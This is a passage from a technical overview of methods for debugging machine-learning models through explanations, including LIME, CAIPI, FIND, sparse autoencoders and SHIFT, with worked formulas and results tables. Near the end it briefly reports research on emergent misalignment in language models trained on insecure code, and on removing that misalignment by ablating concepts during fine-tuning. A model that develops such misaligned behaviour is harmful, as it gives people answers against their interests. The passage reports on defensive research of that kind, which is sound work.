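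Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers that used at most ten words per text, so they knew which words each classifier relied on. LIME found more than 90% of them. But it can only measure the influence of the parts it removes. For photographs, it greys out patches. It couldn't explain a model that labels every sepia-toned picture "retro", because the tone is not in any one patch.

### Adjusting the weights of words

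Kulesza and colleagues built EluciDebug, a prototype that looks like an email program and sorts messages into folders, such as hockey and baseball. It uses Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that scores each folder *c* for a message by

P(*c*) × Π<sub>w</sub> P(*w* | *c*)<sup>f<sub>w</sub></sup>,

where *f*<sub>w</sub> is the number of times word *w* occurs in the message. It estimates the probability of a word in a folder as

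P(*w* | *c*) = (*p*<sub>wc</sub> + *F*<sub>wc</sub>) / Σ<sub>v</sub> (*p*<sub>vc</sub> + *F*<sub>vc</sub>).

*F*<sub>wc</sub> is how often the word occurs in the folder's training messages, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. *p*<sub>wc</sub> is normally 1, which prevents a word that has never occurred in a folder from reducing the product to zero.

A user can express an opinion of a word by changing *p*. Suppose each folder has 1,000 words of training text, the vocabulary has 200 words, and *p* is 1 for every word. If "stanley" occurs four times under hockey and never under baseball, its estimated probability is 5/1,200 under hockey and 1/1,200 under baseball, so each occurrence favours hockey 5 to 1. If the user raises *p* for "stanley" under hockey from 1 to 11, the hockey estimate becomes 15/1,210 and the ratio rises to about 15 to 1.

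EluciDebug shows the words behind each prediction in a word cloud, where larger words favour one folder more strongly, and the folder sizes in a bar chart. Kulesza and colleagues wanted these explanations to be truthful and complete without overwhelming users, and wanted users to see the effect of each correction at once and be able to undo it. Participants who used EluciDebug understood their system 52% better than those who used a traditional one, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently.

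This success depends on the choice of model. Naive Bayes is simple enough to explain almost completely, and it can be corrected immediately. A neural network has no single weight for "stanley" that a user could raise, so researchers usually correct it by changing the data or the training process.

### Deleting words and adding examples

In an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, people with no training in machine learning improved the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting" and "Host". Ten crowd workers each looked at ten posts, each with a LIME explanation of ten words, and marked words the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and trained a new classifier for each worker. In a second round, five new workers examined each of the ten classifiers, which produced 50 new classifiers, and a third round produced 250.

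The workers never saw the web pages on which the original classifier had done badly, but average accuracy on those pages rose with every round. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so three people working in turn could produce a much better classifier in about 11 minutes. The final classifiers were better when the software showed workers posts whose explanations together covered as many influential words as possible, rather than posts chosen at random.

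Deletion suits a word like "Posting", which is irrelevant to the topic wherever it occurs, but it would remove other clues even from contexts where they matter. CAIPI, the method introduced in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018), adds examples instead. The software picks an example the model is uncertain about and shows the user the prediction with a LIME explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right label. If it is right for the wrong reasons, the user marks the parts of the example that should not have counted. For each marked part, the software adds copies of the example with that part changed at random and the label kept the same, so that the part no longer predicts the label.

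Teso and Kersting tested this on pictures of clothing with a small patch in one corner. In the training pictures, the shade of the patch indicated the type of clothing, and in the test pictures it was random. Without corrections, a neural network classified 48% of the test pictures correctly. With one added copy per training picture, it classified 82% correctly, and with several copies per picture, more than 85%.

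These figures come from simulated users who marked every patch and made no mistakes. Nobody would correct tens of thousands of pictures by hand, but someone who recognised the pattern could write a rule to do it.

Another of their tests shows that corrections can also fail. Two rules fitted every picture in a dataset equally well, so the labels alone could not show which was intended. The corrections had little effect on a classifier that could spread its weight over many features, because it could keep using both rules. They had a clear effect on a similar classifier trained to favour using only a few features.

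### Judging whole examples

Marking words helps little when the error comes from how words relate to each other rather than from any single word. Natural language inference, for example, is the task of determining whether one sentence implies another. BERT, an early pretrained language model, tends to predict that it does when the second sentence reuses the words of the first, even for "the judge thanked the lawyer" and "the lawyer thanked the judge".

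*HILDIF* (Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) explained a model's predictions by showing the training examples that influence functions ranked as most important. One expert scored 100 of these examples from 1 to 5 for how closely the kind of shortcut they contained matched that in five chosen test cases. The software made ten reworded copies of each example per point of its score, then trained the model further on the copies.

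Accuracy rose from 1.0% to 20.8% on pairs with shared words where the right answer was no, and fell from 99.6% to 92.7% on those where it was yes. With 5,000 pairs of each kind in the test, the repaired model got about 990 more "no" pairs right and about 340 fewer "yes" pairs. That is a clear gain, but its accuracy on the "no" pairs was still far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Accuracy on the first kind reached only 3.8% when every example received the maximum score instead of the expert's, and 2.1% with the expert's scores but randomly chosen test cases. The method therefore worked best when the expert already knew what the fault was and could pick cases that showed it.

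### Penalising the wrong reasons

A correction can also become part of the loss. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use the input gradient as the explanation. This measures how much the model's output changes when one input value, such as the brightness of a pixel, changes very slightly. A person marks the values that should not matter, and training then minimises

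*L* = Σ<sub>n</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> −*y*<sub>nk</sub> log *ŷ*<sub>nk</sub> + λ<sub>1</sub> Σ<sub>n</sub> Σ<sub>d</sub> (*A*<sub>nd</sub> × ∂/∂*x*<sub>nd</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> log *ŷ*<sub>nk</sub>)<sup>2</sup> + λ<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> θ<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>.

*n* runs over the examples, *k* over the classes and *d* over the input values. The first term is the ordinary loss, which is small when the model gives the correct class a high probability *ŷ*. In the second term, *A*<sub>nd</sub> is 1 if the person has marked value *d* of example *n* as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so this term penalises sensitivity only to the marked values. The last term keeps the weights θ small.

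Ross and colleagues usually set λ<sub>1</sub> to 1,000. If the gradient at one marked pixel is 0.02, the penalty is 1,000 × 0.02<sup>2</sup> = 0.4, which equals the loss from giving the correct class a probability of 67%. Training can therefore lower the loss considerably by making the model less sensitive to that pixel.

They trained a network on handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The patch's shade corresponded to the digit in training but was random in the test. The network classified 55% of the test digits correctly, compared with 96% for a network trained and tested on ordinary digits. Penalising the network for relying on the patches closed this gap. In another test, marking 50 images (0.2% of the data) was enough to make a network switch from one rule to another, as long as some of them appeared in every training step.

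Developers usually choose a setting like λ<sub>1</sub> by trying several values on held-out data, but that fails here because the held-out data contain the same artifact. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ<sub>1</sub> until the penalty is about as large as the ordinary loss. They also point out that gradients can be close to zero when a model is very confident. A model may therefore depend on an input value even when the gradient for that value is small, because a larger change to it might alter the answer.

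*XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2022) turned this approach into a tool for text classifiers. The user sees a score for how much each word contributed to a prediction and clicks on words to reduce or increase their importance, in one text or in all of them. The software then retrains the model with a penalty for differences between the model's word scores and the user's choices.

In a test on film reviews that used recorded human judgements in place of the user's clicks, accuracy on a different set of film reviews rose from 82.0% to as much as 94.5%. The results for hate speech were less consistent. For that task, Lee and colleagues used a correction to ignore the names of groups, such as "muslims", which classifiers often treat as a sign of hate. They applied it to texts the model had classified correctly, to those it had misclassified, or to both. The table shows accuracy, in percent,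 on three datasets from other sources.

| Texts corrected | HatEval | Gab Hate Corpus | Latent Hatred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.5 | 67.2 |
| Classified correctly | 90.1 | 62.3 | 67.9 |
| Classified incorrectly | 86.3 | 67.9 | 70.3 |
| All | 88.4 | 63.8 | 67.0 |

None of these versions improved accuracy on all three datasets, and neither did three others with a slightly different penalty. The models may still have become fairer to the groups in question, but overall accuracy doesn't measure that.

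Two graduate students also timed the work. Correcting the model's explanation took about 60 seconds per text, compared with 110 seconds for marking the important words from scratch.

### Explanations for larger language models

All these models choose from a short list of labels, but a chatbot's answer can contain hundreds of words, each of which would need its own explanation. The right correction is also less obvious. The word "elucidate" is relevant to a question that contains it, so a user who marked it as irrelevant would teach the model to ignore part of the request.

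Bhalla and colleagues' pipeline follows the same cycle, but the person judges qualities rather than single words, using a list of qualities that the preference data reward. The person makes far fewer decisions but still has to recognise the problem in the list.

### Do explanations reveal bugs that nobody suspects?

A well-known experiment with a classifier of wolves and huskies suggests that explanations can help people notice when a model relies on the wrong clue. Ribeiro and colleagues showed the classifier's predictions for ten pictures to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After they saw explanations that highlighted the snow, only three trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow.

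The effect is large, but the conditions were favourable. Snow is easy to see, and the ten pictures included a husky on snow and a wolf without snow, both of which the model misclassified. Almost half the students had thought of snow before seeing any explanation.

Later experiments were less encouraging. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw each model's predictions with heat maps of the pixels that mattered, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. With two of the three kinds of heat map, the median rating was 2 for a model that relied on the background and 4 for a normal model. With the third kind, the median was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the heat maps for the model that relied on the background highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but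 some recommended that model anyway.

Participants firmly rejected models with other faults, such as wrong training labels, but mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. Some kinds of heat map can't reveal certain faults. These maps looked much the same after the researchers replaced the weights in the network's upper layers with random numbers.

In these experiments, people saw pictures that contained the artifact. A team may have no such pictures, or may not know that a detail in them matters. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays and photographs of dogs. They trained models to rely on a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, then tested three kinds of explanation: heat maps, scores for concepts that the user names, and lists of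 influential training examples.

In their user study, 200 people rated models on the same scale of 1 to 5. The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious clues and told the others nothing. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
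| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked without a warning, and that only the concept scores worked with one. This is right if "worked" means that people rejected the faulty model. But among people who had no warning, those given heat maps or concept scores rated the faulty model a point lower than the normal one, while those given no explanation rated it no lower. These explanations seem to have raised some doubt, though not enough to stop anyone from using the model.

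Heat maps can also raise false alarms. For the dog photographs, the researchers scored each heat map on its similarity to an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. Models that relied on the tag scored between 0.71 and 0.88. Normal models given the same tagged photographs scored between 0.73 and 0.81, so a user could hardly have told the two kinds of model apart. Neither heat maps nor concept scores reliably detected the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it directly.

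It is not settled whether explanations help detect spurious clues. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all kinds of explanation when the spurious clue is unknown, and argues that some may detect it. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from current tests might not carry over to real use, and calls for a shared collection of faulty models and datasets with planted clues.

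Explanations are currently more useful for checking a suspected problem than for discovering an unsuspected one. If error analysis suggests that a model relies on a hospital's tag, Adebayo and colleagues advise explaining its predictions for X-rays that have the tag and looking at the class associated with it. Explanations of predictions for other X-rays are unlikely to show the problem.

Ross and colleagues have a method that can be used before anyone suspects a particular fault in the model. They train a model, automatically mark the inputs to which it is most sensitive, and train another model that must avoid them. After several rounds they have a set of models that rely on different inputs, and an expert can choose the most sensible one. On the digits with grey patches, the second model was as accurate as one trained on ordinary digits, but on the newsgroup posts, test accuracy was unstable.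 The expert still has to recognise a bad reason for a prediction, but this is easier when comparing several models than when judging one alone.

### When sensible fixes make the model worse

Someone who corrects predictions one at a time can improve each one and still make the model worse. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni call this a local decision pitfall, citing a 2019 paper by Wu and colleagues (not the one on Errudite).

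Suppose a user sees that a model classified a post about Christianity as atheism because of the word "moral", and stops the model from using that word. The model now classifies that post and five similar ones correctly, but it misclassifies 12 posts about atheism that it had got right only because of "moral". It makes six more mistakes than before, but the user has seen only the corrected post and thinks the model has improved.

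One safeguard is to recalculate the model's overall accuracy after every change and let the user undo the change, but this works only if the test data come from a different source than the training data, like Ribeiro and colleagues' web pages. Test data from the same source can contain the same artifacts. Cleaning the newsgroup data lowered accuracy on held-out posts, so a user who undid every change that lowered this score would have put the artifacts back.

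### What people do with explanations

Unlike the simulated users in the tests of CAIPI and XMD, real people do not give complete and correct feedback. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report a study by Ghai and colleagues in which people corrected only the few features that differed most from what they expected. They were also bad at expressing their corrections as numbers, especially if they had no technical training. Most people can say that "Posting" should not matter, but few could say whether the weight of "church" should be 0.3 or 0.5.

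Some systems therefore ask users only for the direction of a change. In work by Smith-Renner and colleagues, the software raised a word's weight by 20% for the class the user said the word supported and lowered it by 20% for the other class. This gave good results, although it isn't clear why 20% should be the right amount.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw all of a model's internal workings were worse at detecting its mistakes, probably because there was too much to take in. Stumpf and colleagues found that people understood explanations based on rules and keywords more easily than explanations based on similar training examples, and that some could not see why the absence of a word should make a model more certain.

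The findings on trust conflict. Smith-Renner and colleagues found that explanations of a poor model lowered people's trust in it, and that letting people give feedback restored some of that trust. Honeycutt and colleagues found that giving feedback lowered trust, whether or not the model improved afterwards. Depending on the setting, giving feedback may draw people's attention to the model's mistakes or give them a sense of control, but these results don't show which effect will be stronger.

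For debugging, it matters more whether people's trust depends on the quality of the model. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students the same series of predictions with and without explanations. Six believed that the model had learned the correct rule when they saw no explanations, 11 when the explanations came to match the rule, and two when the explanations did not come to match it. The test was easy, because the students knew the rule in advance and the pictures had only nine pixels. But it shows that explanations can lower trust in a model whose predictions look fine.

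Because individual feedback is unreliable, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend combining the judgements of several people and letting them check their corrections before the developers apply them. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment, crowd workers removed about 200 words on average. At least half of the workers had chosen 174 of these words, but all of them had chosen only 68. A majority vote would therefore have kept most of the corrections, while requiring everyone to agree would have discarded about two thirds.

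## Disabling learned features by hand

A neural network makes a decision about a text by computing features, internal quantities that each respond to some pattern in the text, and then adding them up. If one feature responds to the names of newsgroup contributors, switching it off changes every prediction that depends on those names, including predictions nobody has read. In FIND (Feature Investigation and Disabling), Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues had people choose which features to switch off.

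### How FIND shows people a feature

Most of the classifiers in the experiments were small convolutional networks with 30 features each. Ten responded to pairs of neighbouring words, ten to groups of three and ten to groups of four. For each feature, the network scored every group of the right length in a text and used the highest score as the feature's value for that text.

To find the words behind a value, FIND uses layer-wise relevance propagation. This method shares the value out among the neurons that contributed to it, then repeats the step layer by layer until it reaches the words. If neuron *k* receives input from *n* neurons in the layer before, the contribution of neuron *j* is

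z<sub>jk</sub> = x<sub>j</sub>w<sub>jk</sub> + b<sub>k</sub>/*n*,

where x<sub>j</sub> is the neuron's value, w<sub>jk</sub> is the weight of the connection, and b<sub>k</sub> is a constant that the method divides equally among the inputs. If neuron *k* has relevance R<sub>k</sub>, neuron *j* receives

R<sub>j←k</sub> = R<sub>k</sub> × z<sub>jk</sub> / (ε + Σ<sub>j′</sub> z<sub>j′k</sub>).

The tiny number ε keeps the division stable. If two neurons contribute 1.5 and 0.5 to a neuron with a relevance of 1, they receive relevances of 0.75 and 0.25.

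In these networks, only the highest-scoring group of words receives any relevance. FIND collects these groups from all the training texts and shows them as one word cloud per feature, with higher values in a larger font. One cloud contained "love love", "love my" and "loves his".

Researchers still use relevance propagation on much larger models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, use it in a tool that reads out the concepts a language model represents at its intermediate layers.

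### How FIND switches a feature off

The last layer of the network turns the features into probabilities:

**p** = softmax(W**f** + **b**).

Here **f** is the list of feature values, W is a table of weights with a row for each class and a column for each feature, and **b** holds a constant for each class. Softmax takes the exponential of each class's score and divides it by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. FIND inserts a mask Q, a table of the same size as W that initially contains only ones:

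**p** = softmax((W∘Q)**f** + **b**),

where ∘ multiplies matching entries. Disabling a feature means setting its column in Q to zero.

Suppose a text has the feature values (1, 2, 1). The weights are (1, 0.2, 0.5) for class one and (0.2, 1, 0.4) for class two, and there are no constants. Class one scores 1 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.9 and class two scores 0.2 + 2 + 0.4 = 2.6, so class two has a probability of 0.67. Disabling the second feature changes the scores to 1.5 and 0.6, so class one has a probability of 0.71.

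The weights also show which class each feature supports. In the main experiments, ten crowd workers looked at each word cloud and chose the class it was relevant to, or answered that it could be either. FIND disabled the feature if the majority did not choose the class the feature supported. This rule removes both irrelevant features and relevant ones that the network uses for the wrong class.

Finally, the software freezes the part of the network that computes the features and retrains the last layer, which has only 62 parameters for two classes, on the original data. These data still contain the artifact. The layer can no longer use the disabled features to exploit it, but it can use any other feature that responds to it, so a repair can fail if people overlook one.

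### Can people tell good features from bad ones?

In their first experiment, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained networks on very little data, so that some features would be useful and others would reflect coincidences. One task was to classify restaurant reviews as positive or negative, with 500 training examples, and the other was to sort product reviews into four categories, with 100. The researchers used crowd workers' answers to rank each network's 30 features, then disabled them ten at a time. The table shows average F-scores over three networks.

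| Features disabled | Restaurant reviews | Product categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Ten rated highest | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| Middle ten | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| Ten rated lowest | 0.743 | 0.821 |

Disabling a group of features hurt the network's performance more when people had rated that group higher, so people could judge from the word clouds how useful the features were. Disabling the ten lowest-rated features gave a small gain on restaurant reviews, but this result is less certain because the three networks' scores varied by several times that amount.

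The method was less reliable on recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. Disabling the ten features people rated highest lowered the F-score for restaurant reviews from 0.799 to only 0.798, while disabling the middle ten lowered it to 0.785. The researchers suspect that the word clouds, which they had to construct differently for these networks, did not accurately show what the features respond to.

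The recurrent networks lost less than four points on restaurant reviews and less than nine on product categories, even with 20 of their 30 features disabled. Many of the features therefore probably carry the same information. This redundancy would also make an artifact hard to remove, since a network that detects it with ten features may behave almost the same after people disable nine of them.

### Gender bias

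The second experiment tested whether FIND can reduce a social bias. One group of networks classified biographies as belonging to surgeons or nurses, and another detected abusive messages. The abuse data were biased against women, so a network trained on them tends to label harmless texts about women as abusive.

The researchers measured the bias by how far the error rates for texts about men and about women lie from the overall rate:

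false-positive gap = |FPR − FPR<sub>men</sub>| + |FPR − FPR<sub>women</sub>|.

FPR is the false-positive rate. For the abuse detector, this is the share of harmless texts classified as abusive. If it is 10% overall, 5% for texts about men and 16% for texts about women, the gap is 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11. The false-negative gap uses the share of abusive texts classified as harmless. For the biographies, a false positive is a surgeon classified as a nurse.

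| | Biographies: false-positive gap | False-negative gap | F-score | Abuse: false-positive gap | False-negative gap | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Crowd workers' choices | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
| One annotator's choices | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

On the biographies, FIND used the crowd's answers to disable about 11 of the 30 features, and both gaps shrank considerably. Disabling 12 features made the bias worse on abusive messages, and the same networks also showed worse bias on a second collection of abusive comments.

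Workers had been instructed not to treat gendered words as a sign of either class. But many features responded to phrases that combined gender with something relevant, such as "she supervises nursing students" or "these girls are terrible". In the biography task, most workers judged the word clouds for these features relevant to the occupation, so the features were kept. Features that mixed gender with abuse were kept for the same reason. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues don't explain why the bias grew, but the retrained last layer may have relied more on the mixed features once other features were disabled.

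They then asked one annotator to apply a stricter rule and disable every feature whose prominent phrases contained a gendered word, even if the phrases were otherwise relevant. The annotator disabled 12 features on the biographies and 18 on the abusive messages. Both gaps fell below their original values on both datasets, but the abuse detector's F-score fell by four points. On the second collection of abusive comments, only the false-negative gap shrank.

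To use the stricter rule, the researchers had to know that gender was the problem. Crowd workers judging relevance in general were more like a team that doesn't know what to look for, and their judgments did harm in one of the two tasks.

### Texts from other sources

The third experiment again used the Christianity and atheism newsgroups, with the web pages that Ribeiro and colleagues had used as an outside test. About 14 of the 30 features were disabled based on crowd workers' answers. The F-score fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts and rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages. It rose by about 15 points on the atheism pages alone, probably because many of the disabled features responded to contributors' names.

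In the other task, networks trained on clothing reviews had to recognise positive reviews of other things. Disabling six features based on the workers' answers, including the one for "my … year old", helped only a little. On music reviews, the F-score rose from 0.695 to 0.701. Most features in these networks were already relevant, so there was less to repair.

The researchers did not compare this result with disabling 14 features at random. A network with fewer features has less room to memorise accidental details of its training data, so part of the gain on the web pages could have come from having fewer features rather than from people's choice of which ones to disable. This is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the choice of features mattered a great deal in the first experiment.

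### Too many features, and features with several meanings

FIND requires only the trained model and its training data, and people can notice several problems in the same set of word clouds. But the work grows with the number of features. With ten workers per cloud, 30 features take 300 judgements, and the 768 features before BERT's last layer would take 7,680. For such models, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest disabling attention heads instead of individual features. Attention heads are larger components that control how information moves between words.

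Features with several meanings are harder to fix. If a feature responds to both a contributor's name and the word "atheists", disabling it removes the useful information in "atheists" along with the artifact. The features that combined gender with occupation had this problem. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues expected their method to work better with networks that represent concepts separately.

The usual explanation for such features is superposition, the hypothesis that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons and therefore spreads each concept over several neurons. Suppose surgery adds (1, 0) to the activations of two neurons, and male pronouns add (0.6, 0.8). A biography of a male surgeon then gives (1.6, 0.8). Disabling the first neuron removes all the information about surgery and leaves most of the information about gender. Disabling the second leaves some of the gender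 information in the first. Subtracting (0.6, 0.8) removes the gender information and keeps the surgery information, but this requires knowing that direction.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to find such directions without being told what they mean. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, describe it as splitting the activity **x** of one part of a network into

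**x** = Σ<sub>i</sub> *f*<sub>i</sub>(**x**)**v**<sub>i</sub> + **b** + **ε**(**x**).

Each **v**<sub>i</sub> is a fixed direction and *f*<sub>i</sub>(**x**) is how active that feature is on the current input. The constant **b** is the same for every input, and **ε** is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. In the standard design, training minimises

‖**x** − **x̂**‖<sup>2</sup> + λ Σ<sub>i</sub> |*f*<sub>i</sub>(**x**)|,

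where **x̂** is the reconstruction without the error term. The first part rewards accuracy, and the second penalises activity, so that only a few features are active at once. The hope is that a direction that is active on few inputs will correspond to one concept.

Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders on the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The autoencoders had 64 times as many features as there were numbers in the activity, but their reconstruction errors still accounted for 1% to 15% of its variation, and nobody can inspect what those errors contain. Crowd workers found the features much easier to interpret than individual neurons.

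### SHIFT

Nobody could read tens of thousands of features, so Marks and colleagues first select the ones that a classifier actually uses. Their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), has four steps:

1. The software estimates how much each feature affects the classifier's accuracy on its training data and keeps those with a large effect.
2. A person looks at the texts on which each of these features is most active, and at the words it makes more or less likely, and judges whether it is relevant to the task.
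3. The software sets the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, the developers train the repaired classifier a little more on the original data.

Measuring the effects in the first step by actually removing every feature would take too long. The simplest estimate multiplies the slope of the loss with respect to the feature by the change in the feature when it goes to zero:

effect ≈ (∂*L*/∂*f*) × (0 − *f*).

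Removing a feature with an activity of 2 and a slope of −0.3 would raise the loss by about 0.6, nearly halving the probability of the correct label. Because the slope can change as the activity falls to zero, Marks and colleagues used a more accurate version of this estimate that measures the slope at ten points along the way.

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on biographies of professors and nurses. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the labels couldn't show whether the task was about profession or gender. The test data contained equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The classifier used 67 features, and they judged 55 of them irrelevant, including features that promote words associated with women.

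The table shows accuracy in percent. "Gender" is how often the output matches the person's gender instead of the profession, so 50 is ideal. "Worst group" is the accuracy on the combination of gender and profession that the classifier handles worst.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
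| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

After further training, the repaired classifier was about as accurate as one trained on balanced data, although its own labelled data included no female professors or male nurses. Choosing features by human judgement worked as well overall as choosing 55 features by their measured effect on gender, and better on the worst group. Marks and colleagues also wanted to apply SHIFT to neurons, but gave up because they could interpret very few of them.

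### Comparing the two biography experiments

FIND lowered the F-score on biographies by less than two points, while SHIFT raised accuracy by more than 26 points. These results don't show that SHIFT is the better method, because the tests differed. FIND's test biographies came from the same collection as its training data, where gender is a useful clue to occupation, so a network that ignores gender scores lower, whereas SHIFT's test was balanced so that gender is never a useful clue. FIND's gaps in error rates therefore measure its success better than its F-score does, but SHIFT's results don't include them.

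The original faults also differed in severity. FIND's networks could already tell surgeons from nurses quite well, whereas the classifier that SHIFT repaired had learned mostly gender. Repairing a more severe fault can produce a much larger gain.

The most relevant difference for unforeseen side effects is that FIND's judges were crowd workers who did not know what was wrong with the network, while SHIFT's were the researchers, who had built the dataset around gender. Marks and colleagues describe SHIFT as a way to remove unintended signals without knowing them in advance, and nothing in the procedure requires such knowledge. But their experiment doesn't show how well someone unaware of the gender problem would do. FIND's results with abusive messages are a reason to test this.

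### Testing autoencoders as repair tools

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* would be a long job if every test needed a person to read features, so researchers automated SHIFT. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), a language model judges the features, or the software simply picks those with the most influence on a second classifier trained to detect the unwanted cue. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the repair achieves:

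*S* = (*A*<sub>repaired</sub> − *A*<sub>original</sub>) / (*A*<sub>ideal</sub> − *A*<sub>original</sub>).

For the hand-made repair in the table above, without further training, this would be (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares over 200 autoencoders on a version of this test and seven other measures. An autoencoder that reconstructs a network's activity more accurately isn't necessarily better for removing cues. For most designs, autoencoders with more features did worse at this. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a larger autoencoder splits one concept into many narrow features. A person who disables a feature for "woman" might then miss separate ones for women in hospital or in sport.

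They also measured feature absorption, in which a general feature has unexplained gaps. Because a pig is always a mammal, an autoencoder can activate fewer features by leaving pigs out of its mammal feature and using the pig feature to represent both concepts. A feature for words that start with S may respond to 95% of such words but not the rest, for no obvious reason. Its typical examples look convincing, so someone who disables it will probably believe they have removed the whole concept.

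Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow concepts at the same time, were the best at removing cues from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They showed no such advantage on Pythia-160M, an even smaller model.

The automated score turned out to be unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who had also worked on SAEBench, tested it on artificial data made from 16,384 known features. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on these data and built a perfect one from the known features. Even when the test removed only ten features, the perfect autoencoder scored below 11 of the trained ones. When the test removed 500, autoencoders whose features matched the real ones more closely tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.64).

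The number of features removed may partly explain this. If a perfect autoencoder represents the cue with a single feature, removing ten features also removes nine unrelated ones. On Gemma-2-2B, the score could fall as training continued, and Chanin advises against using the score at all.

This casts doubt on small differences in the score. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that a new training method scored higher than the standard one on Pythia-160M but slightly lower on Gemma-2-2B when few features were active. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that one simple way of combining several autoencoders did poorly. Either result could be due more to the test than to the autoencoders.

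The evidence for the problem with larger autoencoders is stronger, because absorption, a separate measure, also got worse with size in nearly every design. Chanin's results don't contradict the original SHIFT experiment, because in that experiment people chose the features and the researchers measured accuracy on real biographies. But a team can't yet rely on this score to choose an autoencoder for its own repair.

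### Are autoencoders necessary?

Autoencoders take a lot of compute to train and add errors of their own, and they would be unnecessary if neurons were already understandable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an old image classifier, were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata now considers most neurons understandable in models with up to trillions of parameters.

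The forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises Goodfire's evidence on language models. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised the loss by only 2.9%, and most neurons responded in one kind of context for one reason. The author finds the work convincing but notes that nobody outside the leading companies can check whether it applies to those companies' models.

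Goodfire's claim about large models seems to conflict with Marks and colleagues' failure to interpret neurons, but they studied a tiny model from 2023. If Goodfire is right, a team could select influential neurons in a large model and judge them directly, much as FIND did. The model would still have far too many neurons to inspect one by one, and even a neuron that is easy to describe might combine gender with occupation.

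### Removing concepts during training

SHIFT repairs a classifier that has already learned the wrong rule. Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, remove unwanted concepts while a language model is being trained on new data. People first inspect directions in the model's internal activity, from a sparse autoencoder or a simpler statistical method, and choose the ones that represent something the model should not learn from the data. During training, the software then replaces the activity **h** with

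**h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **v**)**v**

for each unwanted direction **v** of length 1, assuming that the directions are at right angles. The activity no longer has any component along **v**, so training can't lower the loss by making use of it.

Removing everything along a feature's direction is less selective than subtracting only that feature's contribution. In the male surgeon example, removing everything along (0.6, 0.8) turns (1.6, 0.8) into (0.64, −0.48). This also shrinks the part that represents surgery, because its direction overlaps with the one removed.

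Casademunt and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment caused by insecure code. It made misaligned answers about ten times rarer without changing the training data, requiring examples of the harmful answers, or making the model worse at the task it was trained on. The result is promising for side effects that are hard to filter out, though someone still has to recognise the unwanted concept among the directions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) identifies features that would be natural candidates for disabling.

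### Changing priorities

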